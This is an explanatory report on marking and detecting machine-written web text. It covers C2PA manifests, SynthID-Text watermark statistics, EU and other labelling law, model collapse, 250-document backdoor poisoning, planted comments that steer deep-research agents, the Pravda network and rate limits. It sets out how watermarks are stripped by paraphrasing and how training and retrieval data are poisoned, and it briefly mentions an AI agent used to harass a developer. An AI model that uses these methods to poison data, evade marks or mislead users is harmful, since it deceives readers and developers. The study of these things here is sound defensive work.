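| Who published the page | A signature made with a known company's key | The company may have bought the text from a content farm |
| What tool made it | A hidden mark that one model leaves in its text | The model may have invented the advice, and the mark doesn't name the operator |
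| Whether anyone altered it | A match with a stored fingerprint of the original | The original may have been wrong |
| Whether it is true | Trying the advice on a kettle | True advice can come from a site that hides its owner |

TomWikiAssist told Wikipedia's editors that it was an AI agent as soon as they asked, but they still had to check every article for accuracy.

EU law deliberately separates these claims. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the marks that AI companies must add to their output show how content was made, not who made it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) adds that a visible AI label isn't meant to tell readers whether the content is trustworthy.

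### Signed metadata

The best-known provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets out how to attach a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. If an operator uses an AI image editor to make a picture of a kettle, the editor first lists statements such as "an AI model generated this image" and "the user cropped it". It then computes a hash of the image, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Finally, it bundles the statements with the hash and signs the bundle with a private key.

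Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Under the C2PA specification, a validator checks the signature first, then the time stamp, and then whether the signer's certificate is still valid. It then checks the statements attached to the image, any earlier files that went into it, and finally the image itself. If someone has changed the image since it was signed, the hash no longer matches.

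The signature usually belongs to the company that made the software or camera, not to the person using it, as the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. A valid signature therefore means that a certain editing program attests to the list of statements. The working group's draft adds an optional statement in which a named person proves control of a digital identity and describes their part in the work. Without it, the manifest may contain no information about the operator, even if it describes the tool in detail.

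A manifest is much easier to delete than to forge. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many programs drop it when they save a file. A checker then gives the same result as for the billions of files that never had a manifest. Under the Commission's code, images, audio and video should therefore also carry an invisible watermark in the content itself, which is harder to remove.

Provenance is harder to attach to written pages. C2PA's guidance gives text as an example of a format that doesn't support embedding, so the publisher stores the manifest separately. The web server can point to it in a C2PA link header, a line sent with the page that readers don't normally see. This works for people who fetch the page from that server, but if someone copies the article to another site, the header isn't copied with it.

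### How a text watermark works

A text watermark has to be encoded in the choice of words. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and often several would do. Vinegar, for example, can "remove", "dissolve" or "clear" limescale. A watermark uses a secret key to nudge the choice among them.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, watermarks text by influencing which token is chosen next. A function uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to score every candidate for the next token 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. In the simplest version, the software draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full system runs many such rounds as a knockout tournament.

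To test a passage, the detector uses the key to recalculate the score of each token and takes the average. Text from a person or another model should average about 0.5. To find the average for watermarked text, let C be the chance that both draws produce the same token. If they do, the winner scores 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so it scores 1 three-quarters of the time. The expected average is

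C/2 + 3(1 − C)/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

With C at 0.5, that comes to 0.625. The average score of n unmarked tokens varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A 200-token passage that averages 0.625 is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations above 0.5, and about one unmarked passage in 5,000 would score that high. At 50 tokens, the same average is only 1.8 standard deviations above 0.5, and about one unmarked passage in 26 would reach it.

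Predictable text carries a weaker watermark. If an answer is mostly fixed facts and C rises to 0.9, the expected average drops to 0.525, and the detector needs about 5,000 tokens for the same confidence that 200 gave before. Running more rounds gets more evidence from each token, but the watermark remains hard to detect in short or factual passages.

Editing also weakens the signal more than one might expect, because each score depends on five consecutive tokens. If someone replaces one token in five at random, a given run of five has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of surviving intact. The 200-token passage's overall score then falls from 3.5 standard deviations to about 1.2, which is too low to count as evidence.

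Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that users rated the quality of watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a live trial of nearly 20 million Gemini responses. However, in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2025), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained language models to paraphrase watermarked text, and these models evaded every watermark the team tested, including ones they hadn't been trained against.

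Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a bigger gap. SynthID-Text works in the software that picks each token, so an operator who runs that software can leave out the watermark. Researchers have tried building the watermark into the model itself. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) surveyed those attempts and found that the watermarks didn't hold up under common modifications, such as further training or merging two models.

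The Commission's code gives a fair picture of text watermarking in mid-2026. It treats 200 tokens, perhaps 150 English words, as the shortest text that a company can watermark with even basic reliability, and exempts anything shorter. It also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead. It doesn't mention volunteer moderators or search engines, though they probably have the most use for such a tool.

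Each company's detector also finds only that company's mark. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service. Until they do, a moderator checking a suspicious post may have to try one detector after another.

### Labels, headers and proof of what ran

Publishers can also say that a machine wrote the page. The EU has designed a free icon for this with the letters "AI". The version for wholly machine-made items adds the word "generated", and the one for altered items adds "modified", because people in user tests understood the icon better with a word attached. On a written page, the icon might go near the headline, where readers can see it without clicking.

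A publisher can put the same information in a form that crawlers read. Bandara and colleagues propose a page format for agents with four levels of human supervision and a signed chain recording where the content came from. A search engine could then distinguish pages that an editor had approved from pages that nobody had read. But a signature on "a human reviewed this" proves only who made the statement. The operator of the kettle site could set its agent to claim the highest level of supervision on every page.

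Labels, such as the nofollow tag on paid links, are easy to leave off and can also be false. On Moltbook, people posed as agents, and *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

Their system would let outsiders check such claims. The operator publishes a document specifying the agent's configuration, including its model and tools, and each output comes with proof that it fits that configuration. One form of proof is a notarised record of the encrypted exchange with the model provider, which can keep passwords and private prompts hidden. In the researchers' tests, calls with this kind of proof typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones.

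A record like this would have helped Scott Shambaugh, who had only the operator's word that the "soul document" was genuine. But the operator would have had to set it up before the attack, and someone planning harassment has no reason to. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that whoever runs the agent can also withhold inconvenient outputs.

### Why plain text is the hardest case

Suppose a commercial model writes 600 tokens about descaling kettles and adds a watermark. The operator's agent passes the draft through a small open model to vary the style, which weakens or removes the watermark. The agent publishes the result with an honest label and a link to a signed manifest. A week later, another site copies the three best paragraphs without the label. A chatbot then reads the copy and answers a question in its own words. The answer contains the original advice, but nothing in it connects that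 advice to the first model or publisher.

A photograph can also lose its manifest, but copies usually keep most of the picture, so a watermark in a photograph is more likely to survive than one in text, which people often reword for good reasons.

The code's categories are hard to apply to a web page. The code classes text inside an HTML file, the format of ordinary web pages, as "containerised", which requires both signed metadata and a watermark. But it classes text shown on a website as "free-form", which requires only a watermark. An agent that produces finished HTML files might therefore need both, while a chatbot whose answer someone pastes into the same page would need only a watermark.

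An operator can avoid all of this by choosing a model that adds no mark. The European Commission (2026) reports that the code had 266 signatories by 18 November 2026, of which 103 had signed the part on marking and detection. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three Chinese companies known for open-weight models, aren't on the list. Signing is voluntary, and companies that haven't signed can comply with the law in other ways, but they will have to show regulators how.

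### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed this year, gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deadline has just passed. The Act puts different duties on providers, who develop an AI system and release it or put it to use under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally.

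Providers must make their systems' text, images, audio and video detectable as machine-made. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and machine-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's examples of such text include a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease. The rule doesn't cover product descriptions unless they make claims about things like health or safety. An article on whether limescale harms your kidneys would need a label, but advice on descaling a kettle probably wouldn't.

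Publishers can skip the label saying that a machine wrote the text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, not just a quick look for spelling mistakes. The responsible person or company should also publish contact details. This exemption is sensible for honest publishers, but a dishonest one can invent an editor.

The EU AI Act formally covers publishers who run an open model on a private or rented machine. Article 50 requires those who build a working system around a model to mark its output, even if the system is open source, but it places no such duty on those who release only a model. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both provider and deployer, so an operator who connects an open model to a publishing account probably has to watermark its own articles. The Act also applies to deployers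 outside the EU if they expect people in the EU to see the material.

Enforcement is difficult because text without a watermark looks the same whether a person wrote it or an operator switched the watermark off, and a regulator would still have to find the operator. The fines are also small for small publishers. For small businesses, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a site with a turnover of €2,000 would risk at most €60.

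The labelling duty also exempts purely personal, non-professional use. If the operator of MJ Rathbun really was running a private experiment, the attack on Shambaugh might not have needed a label even under today's rules.

The guidelines are stricter about agents that deal with people directly. Providers should design these agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The examples include coding agents and bots on social networks, so MJ Rathbun's exchanges on GitHub seem to qualify. The Act requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosing whom the agent acts for comes from the Commission's reading of the Act, which isn't binding and which a court could reject.

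The guidelines are harder to apply to OpenAI's agents in the wiki incident. The guidelines exempt messages that only machines will see, and the agents were writing for one another. But they wrote on public pages that a moderator was reading, so the exemption is hard to claim.

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, audio and video. AI services must add visible labels in many cases and put hidden metadata in the files they produce, including a name or code for the provider. Online platforms must look for that metadata and warn readers about material that appears to be machine-made. Anyone who posts machine-made material on a Chinese platform must declare it, including publishers who also host their own sites. In practice, the measures largely do not reach publishers' own sites if they are hosted abroad.

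California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2026, after lawmakers postponed it from January. It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate. Because it doesn't cover text or smaller providers, it doesn't bind a self-hosted publisher of articles.

### Marking honest content instead

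Some people propose marking genuine material instead of fakes. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued at the end of 2025 that fingerprinting real media would be more practical than fingerprinting fakes. For web pages, the argument is that honest publishers have a reason to keep their marks intact, while spammers have a reason to remove theirs. A spammer can remove a watermark with some rewording, but needs another publisher's key to forge its signature. If enough honest publishers sign their pages, readers and search engines can favour signed pages without having to detect every machine-written one.

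A missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the page. Suppose that half of 1,000 new pages are machine-written, and that 300 of those keep the marks identifying them as machine-written. Of the 700 unmarked pages, 200 (29%) are still machine-written, and those probably include most of the spam.

Counting a missing signature against a page harms honest authors who don't sign. Suppose 100 of the 500 human authors sign their pages and nobody else does. A search engine that demoted every unsigned page would push down all 500 machine-written pages, along with 400 written by people. Some of those people may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and many more will never have heard of signing. TrustRank had the same problem with honest sites that nobody linked to.

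Dishonest publishers would probably use signatures too. The kettle site's operator can sign pages, and the signatures would be valid because a signature shows who signed a page, not who wrote it. If signed pages ranked higher, operators would probably trade signatures as they do links.

Signing makes more sense when a publisher promises to sign everything. If a water company announces that it signs all its hardness tables, readers can reasonably suspect an unsigned table in its name without becoming more suspicious of unsigned pages from publishers that made no such promise.

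## Contamination of training data and AI answers

AI systems take in a lot of web text, and most web text carries no reliable mark of who or what wrote it. Contamination occurs when unwanted machine-made or planted text gets into a model's training data or into the pages an assistant looks up. The term covers three harms that work in different ways.

Suppose thousands of sites publish machine-written advice on descaling kettles. If developers train new models mainly on that advice, and later models on what those models write, unusual facts may disappear, such as which kettles vinegar damages. This loss of quality and variety over generations is called model collapse, and it can happen without anyone intending it, whereas data poisoning is deliberate. A company that sells descaler might plant text to make a model trained on it behave as the company wants. The company could also post a false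 claim on a forum for an assistant to find while answering a question, which would make the answer wrong without changing the model.

### A bell curve that shrinks

The simplest example of model collapse uses numbers instead of text. You draw 100 numbers from a bell curve and calculate their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). You then draw 100 numbers from a new bell curve with that mean and variance, and repeat the process.

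The variance tends to shrink because a sample's numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean. With n numbers, the new curve's expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the old one's, a standard result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026) restate in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, and after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

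The curve's centre also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from where it started. A few runs with unusually high variance raise the average to 37%. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left.

Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant but doesn't prevent the collapse. The average variance holds steady only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs while it shrinks in nearly all the others. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proved that repeated refitting ends in collapse unless the samples grow fast enough or the old data stay in use.

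Something similar happens to rare facts in text. If one page in a hundred mentions that vinegar damages a certain kettle, a random sample of 100 pages has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't pass it on.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. According to Ott's summary of the research, models lose rare patterns first, while their average performance still looks stable. Later models produce a narrower range of text, make more factual errors and, in extreme cases, write nonsense. But these early studies largely assumed that each generation's data replaced the earlier data.

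### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep the old data and add synthetic data to it. They derived an exact answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In their setup, each generation adds one batch of synthetic data made by the previous model.

If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the data, and its noise adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is then proportional to

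1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Old data replaced | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | 1.64 |

The team saw the same pattern in small language models trained on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output made the next model worse, while adding the output to the original stories left the error unchanged or slightly lower. Adding output also makes the dataset bigger, so the researchers tried replacing the old data with synthetic sets as large as the combined ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

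These models were tiny by current standards, with between 9 million and 125 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows that models can stay close to a starting collection, whether or not people wrote it. An image model did less well. Even with the original photographs of faces kept, its error rose slowly and its pictures seemed to lose details such as glasses.

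### What fresh text adds

Keeping old data limits the damage but gives a model no new information about the world. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) shows that for any estimate based on later synthetic data, there is one at least as good that uses only the original data. A model therefore needs fresh information to improve.

They also calculate how much difference fresh information makes in a simple model of next-word prediction. Suppose each generation trains on n examples, discards the old ones, and gets a share a of its examples from the real world. If R₀ is the first model's squared error, the error eventually settles at

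R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1)/n)(1 − a)²)

With n = 100, the error levels off at 100 times R₀ with no fresh data, about 5 times R₀ with 10% fresh data, and 1.3 times R₀ with 50%. If the training sets also grow without limit from one generation to the next, any fixed share of fresh data eventually reduces the error to zero.

Bakshi and Chakraborty then trained a small GPT-2-type model on film plots. Training only on synthetic plots ruined the model. Accumulating old plots kept it roughly stable, and so did adding the same number of fresh plots each round to a growing set of synthetic ones. It seems to have improved only when fresh plots made up a fixed share of every round. The share needed is unclear because the paper gives it as both a quarter and three-quarters.

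In practice, developers both keep old data and collect new text, often without knowing which parts are synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer studied this combination using bell curves. If the first sample has 100 real numbers and nobody throws anything away, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even if everything added later is synthetic. For the estimates to become exactly right in the long run, the amounts of fresh information must add up without limit. Each round contributes

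(share of the new batch that is real) × (new batch's share of all the data)

If all batches are the same size, the second factor shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Any fixed share of real data is then enough, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

But that series grows very slowly. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean converges as fast as with purely real data, so doubling the data halves the squared error. When 90% is synthetic, halving the squared error takes roughly 32 times as much data. A web full of machine-written text could therefore greatly slow models' progress without making them collapse.

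How developers select training text also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes small models trained on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. Fresh sentences stopped the decline, and keeping every past dataset prevented it. Keeping the half of the output to which the model assigned the highest probability caused a faster decline than keeping a random half. A quality filter that favours predictable writing could have the same effect by discarding the rare material most needed to train a later model.

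### From a crowded web to a collapsed model

Machine-written text is a growing share of the web. This supports the first step of the popular argument that agents fill the web with their text, developers train models on it, and the models collapse as a result. The later steps are weaker.

It assumes that new text replaces old text. Web archives keep their 2015 pages when an agent publishes in 2026, and training sets have grown over time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

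It also assumes that no new information is added. But people are still writing, and machine-written pages can also contain new information, such as recent measurements of water hardness. The bigger worry may be that people will stop publishing because AI assistants send fewer visitors to the pages they use, which would shrink the supply of new information.

Finally, the argument assumes that developers train on unfiltered crawls. FineWeb2, a public collection of training text in more than a thousand languages, starts with Common Crawl, filters it by language and quality, and removes duplicates. Other developers may filter more or less, and a public collection can't show what the largest companies do.

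Filtering out machine-written text can work even if the detector is mediocre. Suppose half of 1,000 documents are human-written. A detector that removes 2% of those and misses 20% of the machine-written ones keeps 490 human-written documents and 100 machine-written ones, which raises the human-written share from 50% to 83%.

It is less clear that developers should remove everything a detector flags. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that scores whole collections for signs of synthetic text. In a training experiment, they found that the contaminated text caused no loss of accuracy, but that removing more documents than were synthetic risked causing harm. The experiment was too small to show that contamination is harmless to large models.

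The popular argument doesn't establish that models will collapse. For that to happen, developers would have to discard the old data, get almost no fresh information and fail to filter, and keep doing so for several generations of models. The research on collapse better supports a narrower worry, that rare knowledge will become scarcer and each improvement will take more data.

### Spam in the Slovak web

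Filters also let a lot through. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) examined the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which were crawled between 2013 and 2024. They gave an AI agent tools for searching and counting the documents and asked it to look for systematic defects, without telling it what kind to expect.

In each of three runs, the agent found the same apparent spam network. It had 1,408,437 documents, or 5.3% of the collection, on 2,851 site addresses under firebaseapp.com and web.app, which belong to Google's Firebase hosting service. The documents were longer than average, so they contained 12.3% of the words. The network was nearly absent before 2022, but in one crawl from early 2023 it accounted for 38.7% of the Slovak documents.

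The filters failed because they were designed to catch other problems. The language filter classified the pages as Slovak with high confidence, and the duplicate filter found almost no copies because the pages differed from one another. Stricter settings wouldn't have helped much, since the researchers found that 86.6% of the network's pages would have passed them, compared with 52.0% of the rest of the collection.

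The estimate of how much of this is defective is based on only 19 documents. A native speaker, who wasn't told where each document came from, judged 74% of them defective, compared with 8% of a random sample from the whole collection. With so few documents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 88%, so the network could have put between about 720,000 and 1.24 million defective documents into the collection. Blocking both domains would remove them all, along with some decent pages.

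Each search run cost less than $3. A person reading 300 random documents would also expect to find about 16 from the network. The same language model, shown 300 random documents without any search tools, proposed the network as a defect at a cost of $1.22. It seems nobody had looked closely at the Slovak pages before.

The study didn't train a model on the collection with and without the spam, so the spam's effect on a model is unknown. The study also can't show how many operators were behind the 2,851 addresses, which the hosting service is better placed to find out.

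### Poisoning with 250 documents

If a spam network of that size affects a model, it does so by making up a noticeable share of the training data. Researchers used to assume that poisoning also required a fixed share. If that share were 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison a training set of 260 billion tokens.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to create a backdoor in a language model, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned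 documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

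Gibberish is easy to measure but not very useful to an attacker. The researchers also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. In a separate test, they added poisoned examples to the later stage in which developers teach an already trained model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples also largely determined whether a trigger could switch off the refusals. Someone who only publishes web pages normally has no access to the examples used at that stage.

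The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so the study doesn't show that anyone could poison a leading model by publishing 250 pages. A real attacker's pages would first have to get through crawling, sampling and filtering. If one page in ten reached the archive and half of those passed the filters, the attacker would need to publish about 5,000 pages to get 250 through. At the five cents a page assumed for the kettle site, those would cost $250, so the losses may not deter attackers much. A better defence may be that the attacker can't see which pages got through, or test the result until the developer releases the model. The attacker also has to get the trigger phrase into somebody's prompt.

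The study casts doubt on whether a training set's enormous size makes it safe, though the results might differ for models with far more than 13 billion parameters or for subtler attacks, such as making a model favour one company's products.

### When an assistant finds a false page

An attacker may be able to change an AI system's answers without influencing its training. Many assistants look up web pages as they answer, including pages where anyone can comment. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this weakness in assistants that run many searches on one question and write a report with citations.

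In one study, researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three openly available agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users supply the content. The agents repeatedly retrieved the same pages for different questions on a topic, so one comment on such a page could affect many answers.

To avoid misleading real people, the team posted nothing online. Instead, its software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the text of one frequently retrieved page. The agents retrieved that page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the system, and named the invented product or business in 22% to 37% of all reports. The paper's summary gives a higher range, 38% to 51%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page, as the detailed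 results show.

After retrieving the altered page, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that language models are more likely to discount claims about unknown cryptocurrencies. In another test, with 460 questions about medical supplements, one of the agents recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

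These results come from older, openly available systems running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The team couldn't test commercial systems without posting false claims on the live web, but it checked which sources those systems cite. User-supplied pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent. The simulation also left out moderators, who might delete a planted comment before a search engine copied it. After an early version of the paper came out, however, moderators of online communities about supplements said people were already trying this kind of manipulation, and changed their rules.

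The obvious defence is to block sites with user-supplied content. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for one agent, its average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still argue that blocking makes reports worse, because their scoring method may not measure the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question like how to cancel a broadband contract, but their figures give it little support.

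Detecting the planted text was harder. One common filter looks for the awkward, unpredictable wording that some attacks produce. But here the planted sentences read more smoothly than the real comments, so the filter would have tended to remove the real comments and keep the advertising.

### Machine-written sources in ordinary answers

AI assistants can rely on weak sources even when nobody has planted a page for them to find. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-written.

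The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers say environmental questions had the highest share, but in their figures the share was highest for health questions, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for environmental questions.

The true share may be higher. When the researchers tested Pangram on articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31% of them. If it missed the same share here, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written. Both figures are within the 10% to 24% range found in studies of the whole web, so there's no sign that the four assistants together strongly prefer or avoid AI-written pages.

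The audit didn't check whether these pages were accurate. Some came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a researcher may have used AI to improve the English. The flagged pages were spread over 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which had only one flagged page, so a list of bad sites would catch few of them. The auditors checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI, so an assistant that relied on publishers to label machine-written pages would have missed all 200.

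### The Pravda network

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI answers by mass publishing. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, so some researchers suspected that they were intended for AI systems.

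In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. But when Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

The findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. NewsGuard asked about 15 false claims the network had already spread, so its figure is closer to the risk for someone who has heard one of those claims and asks a chatbot about it. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users see Russian propaganda in AI answers.

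The studies disagree more about the cause. NewsGuard took its results as evidence that the network was flooding the web to shape what models learn and retrieve. Alyukov and colleagues found that the links appeared mostly on topics with little reliable coverage, known as data voids. If nobody else has written about an alleged incident in a small Ukrainian town, an assistant searching for it may find only the network's version. Their study was small. If their explanation is right, the network doesn't need millions of articles, because a few pages can fill a void. Their explanation also suggests that reliable pages on these topics are needed, because blocking the network's sites removes the false answer without supplying a true one.

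### How many pages, and how long to repair

| Harm | Pages needed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Model collapse | Enough to dominate the training data for several generations | Train the next model on archived and fresh text |
| Data poisoning | About 250 in the training data, for the gibberish test | Remove the documents and retrain, or train further on clean text |
| False page in an answer | Sometimes one | Delete the page, correct it or stop retrieving it |

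A false page is the easiest of these problems to cause and usually the quickest to fix. A moderator can delete a planted comment in seconds, though a search engine may keep showing the old text until it crawls the page again. Readers can also use the assistant's citation to see where the claim came from. Google now applies its spam rules to attempts to manipulate its AI answers.

Poisoning is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, which ordinary tests are unlikely to include. Even a developer who knows about a backdoor may not know which documents caused it, and retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Further training on clean text is cheaper, but in the language-switching test it weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

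Model collapse would take the longest to develop, and developers would have several chances to notice it if they tested for rare knowledge as well as average performance. They could then retrain on older archives. But an archive from 2020 can't supply facts about 2026, and retraining couldn't recover those facts if people had stopped recording them because nobody visited their sites any more.

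## Rate limits: how much one publisher may post

Spam networks and content farms depend on volume, so one response is a rate limit, which caps the number of items that one account, person or address may post in a given time. Whoever sets the limit has to decide what to count, over what period, and whose limit each item counts toward.

Many academic venues have capped submissions because AI has made papers much easier to write. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) and Lawford's *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) each list several of the caps described below.

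| Venue | Limit | Whose allowance it uses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a server for research papers | 2 submissions a month | The submitter's |
| PVLDB, a database journal | 2 papers a month and 12 a year | Every author's |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in 24 months | Every author's |
| ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference | 25 papers | Every author's |
| US National Institutes of Health | 6 grant applications a year | The lead researcher's |
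| Amazon's self-publishing service | 3 new books a day | The publisher's |

The last column matters as much as the numbers. Five researchers who write all their papers together can submit ten a month to arXiv by taking turns as the submitter, but only two to PVLDB.

Under a rate limit of three pages a day, the fourth page has to wait even if it is the best of them and its author would gladly pay. A fee, by contrast, lets people post as much as they are willing to pay for. A proof-of-work puzzle works like a fee, except that the poster's computer must do a long calculation before each post. A quality test can reject someone's first item or accept their thousandth. arXiv also has a quality test. Since May 2026 it has banned authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, such as a paper that still contains a chatbot's offer to make changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban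 for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

### What an account is worth to an abuser

A simple formula shows when a cap should deter abuse:

profit per account = (pages per day × days before removal × gain per page) − cost of the account

A publisher's gain from a page is what the page earns before its removal, minus the cost of writing it. In an invented example, an account is capped at 3 pages a day, gains 2 cents a page and is removed after 30 days. It brings in $1.80, so an account that costs more than that isn't worth having. Without the cap, an account posting 1,000 pages a day would bring in $600 over the same period.

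A cap therefore works only if new accounts are expensive. To post 1,000 pages a day under the cap, an operator needs 334 accounts, which means posing as 334 people (a Sybil attack). At 50 cents each, the accounts cost $167 and bring in $601. At $2 each, they cost $668 and the operator loses money.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of caps, because a slow account is harder to notice. Suppose moderators catch an account posting 1,000 pages a day after two days, but take a year to catch one posting three a day. The fast account earns $40 before being caught, and the slow one earns $21.90. The cap cuts the posting rate by 99.7% but income by less than half.

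An operator can also use the allowance to post only the most profitable pages. If gains are spread evenly from 0 to 4 cents and an agent can predict them, the best three of 1,000 pages earn nearly 4 cents each. That makes the account worth about $3.60, twice the original figure.

Caps do more against contamination that takes many pages than against contamination that takes only one. At three pages a day, publishing the 5,000 pages in the earlier poisoning example would take one account four and a half years, or 100 accounts 17 days. But a single planted comment may be enough to mislead an AI assistant, and no practical cap would prevent a single post.

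### arXiv's two papers a month

Researchers use arXiv to share papers, often before peer review. The science writer Cutts (2026) reports in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* that arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators. Monthly submissions rose from 17,271 in November 2022 to 40,363 in September 2026, when there were about 135 for each moderator.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators restrained the few submitters who went far above it. AI has made that limit hard to judge, so on 1 October 2026 arXiv temporarily capped every submitter at two new papers per calendar month while it improves its moderation tools. 闻乐 (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards the cap, since they also take up moderators' time, but papers withdrawn before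 arXiv announces them don't.

Submissions rose despite the author cap, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays.

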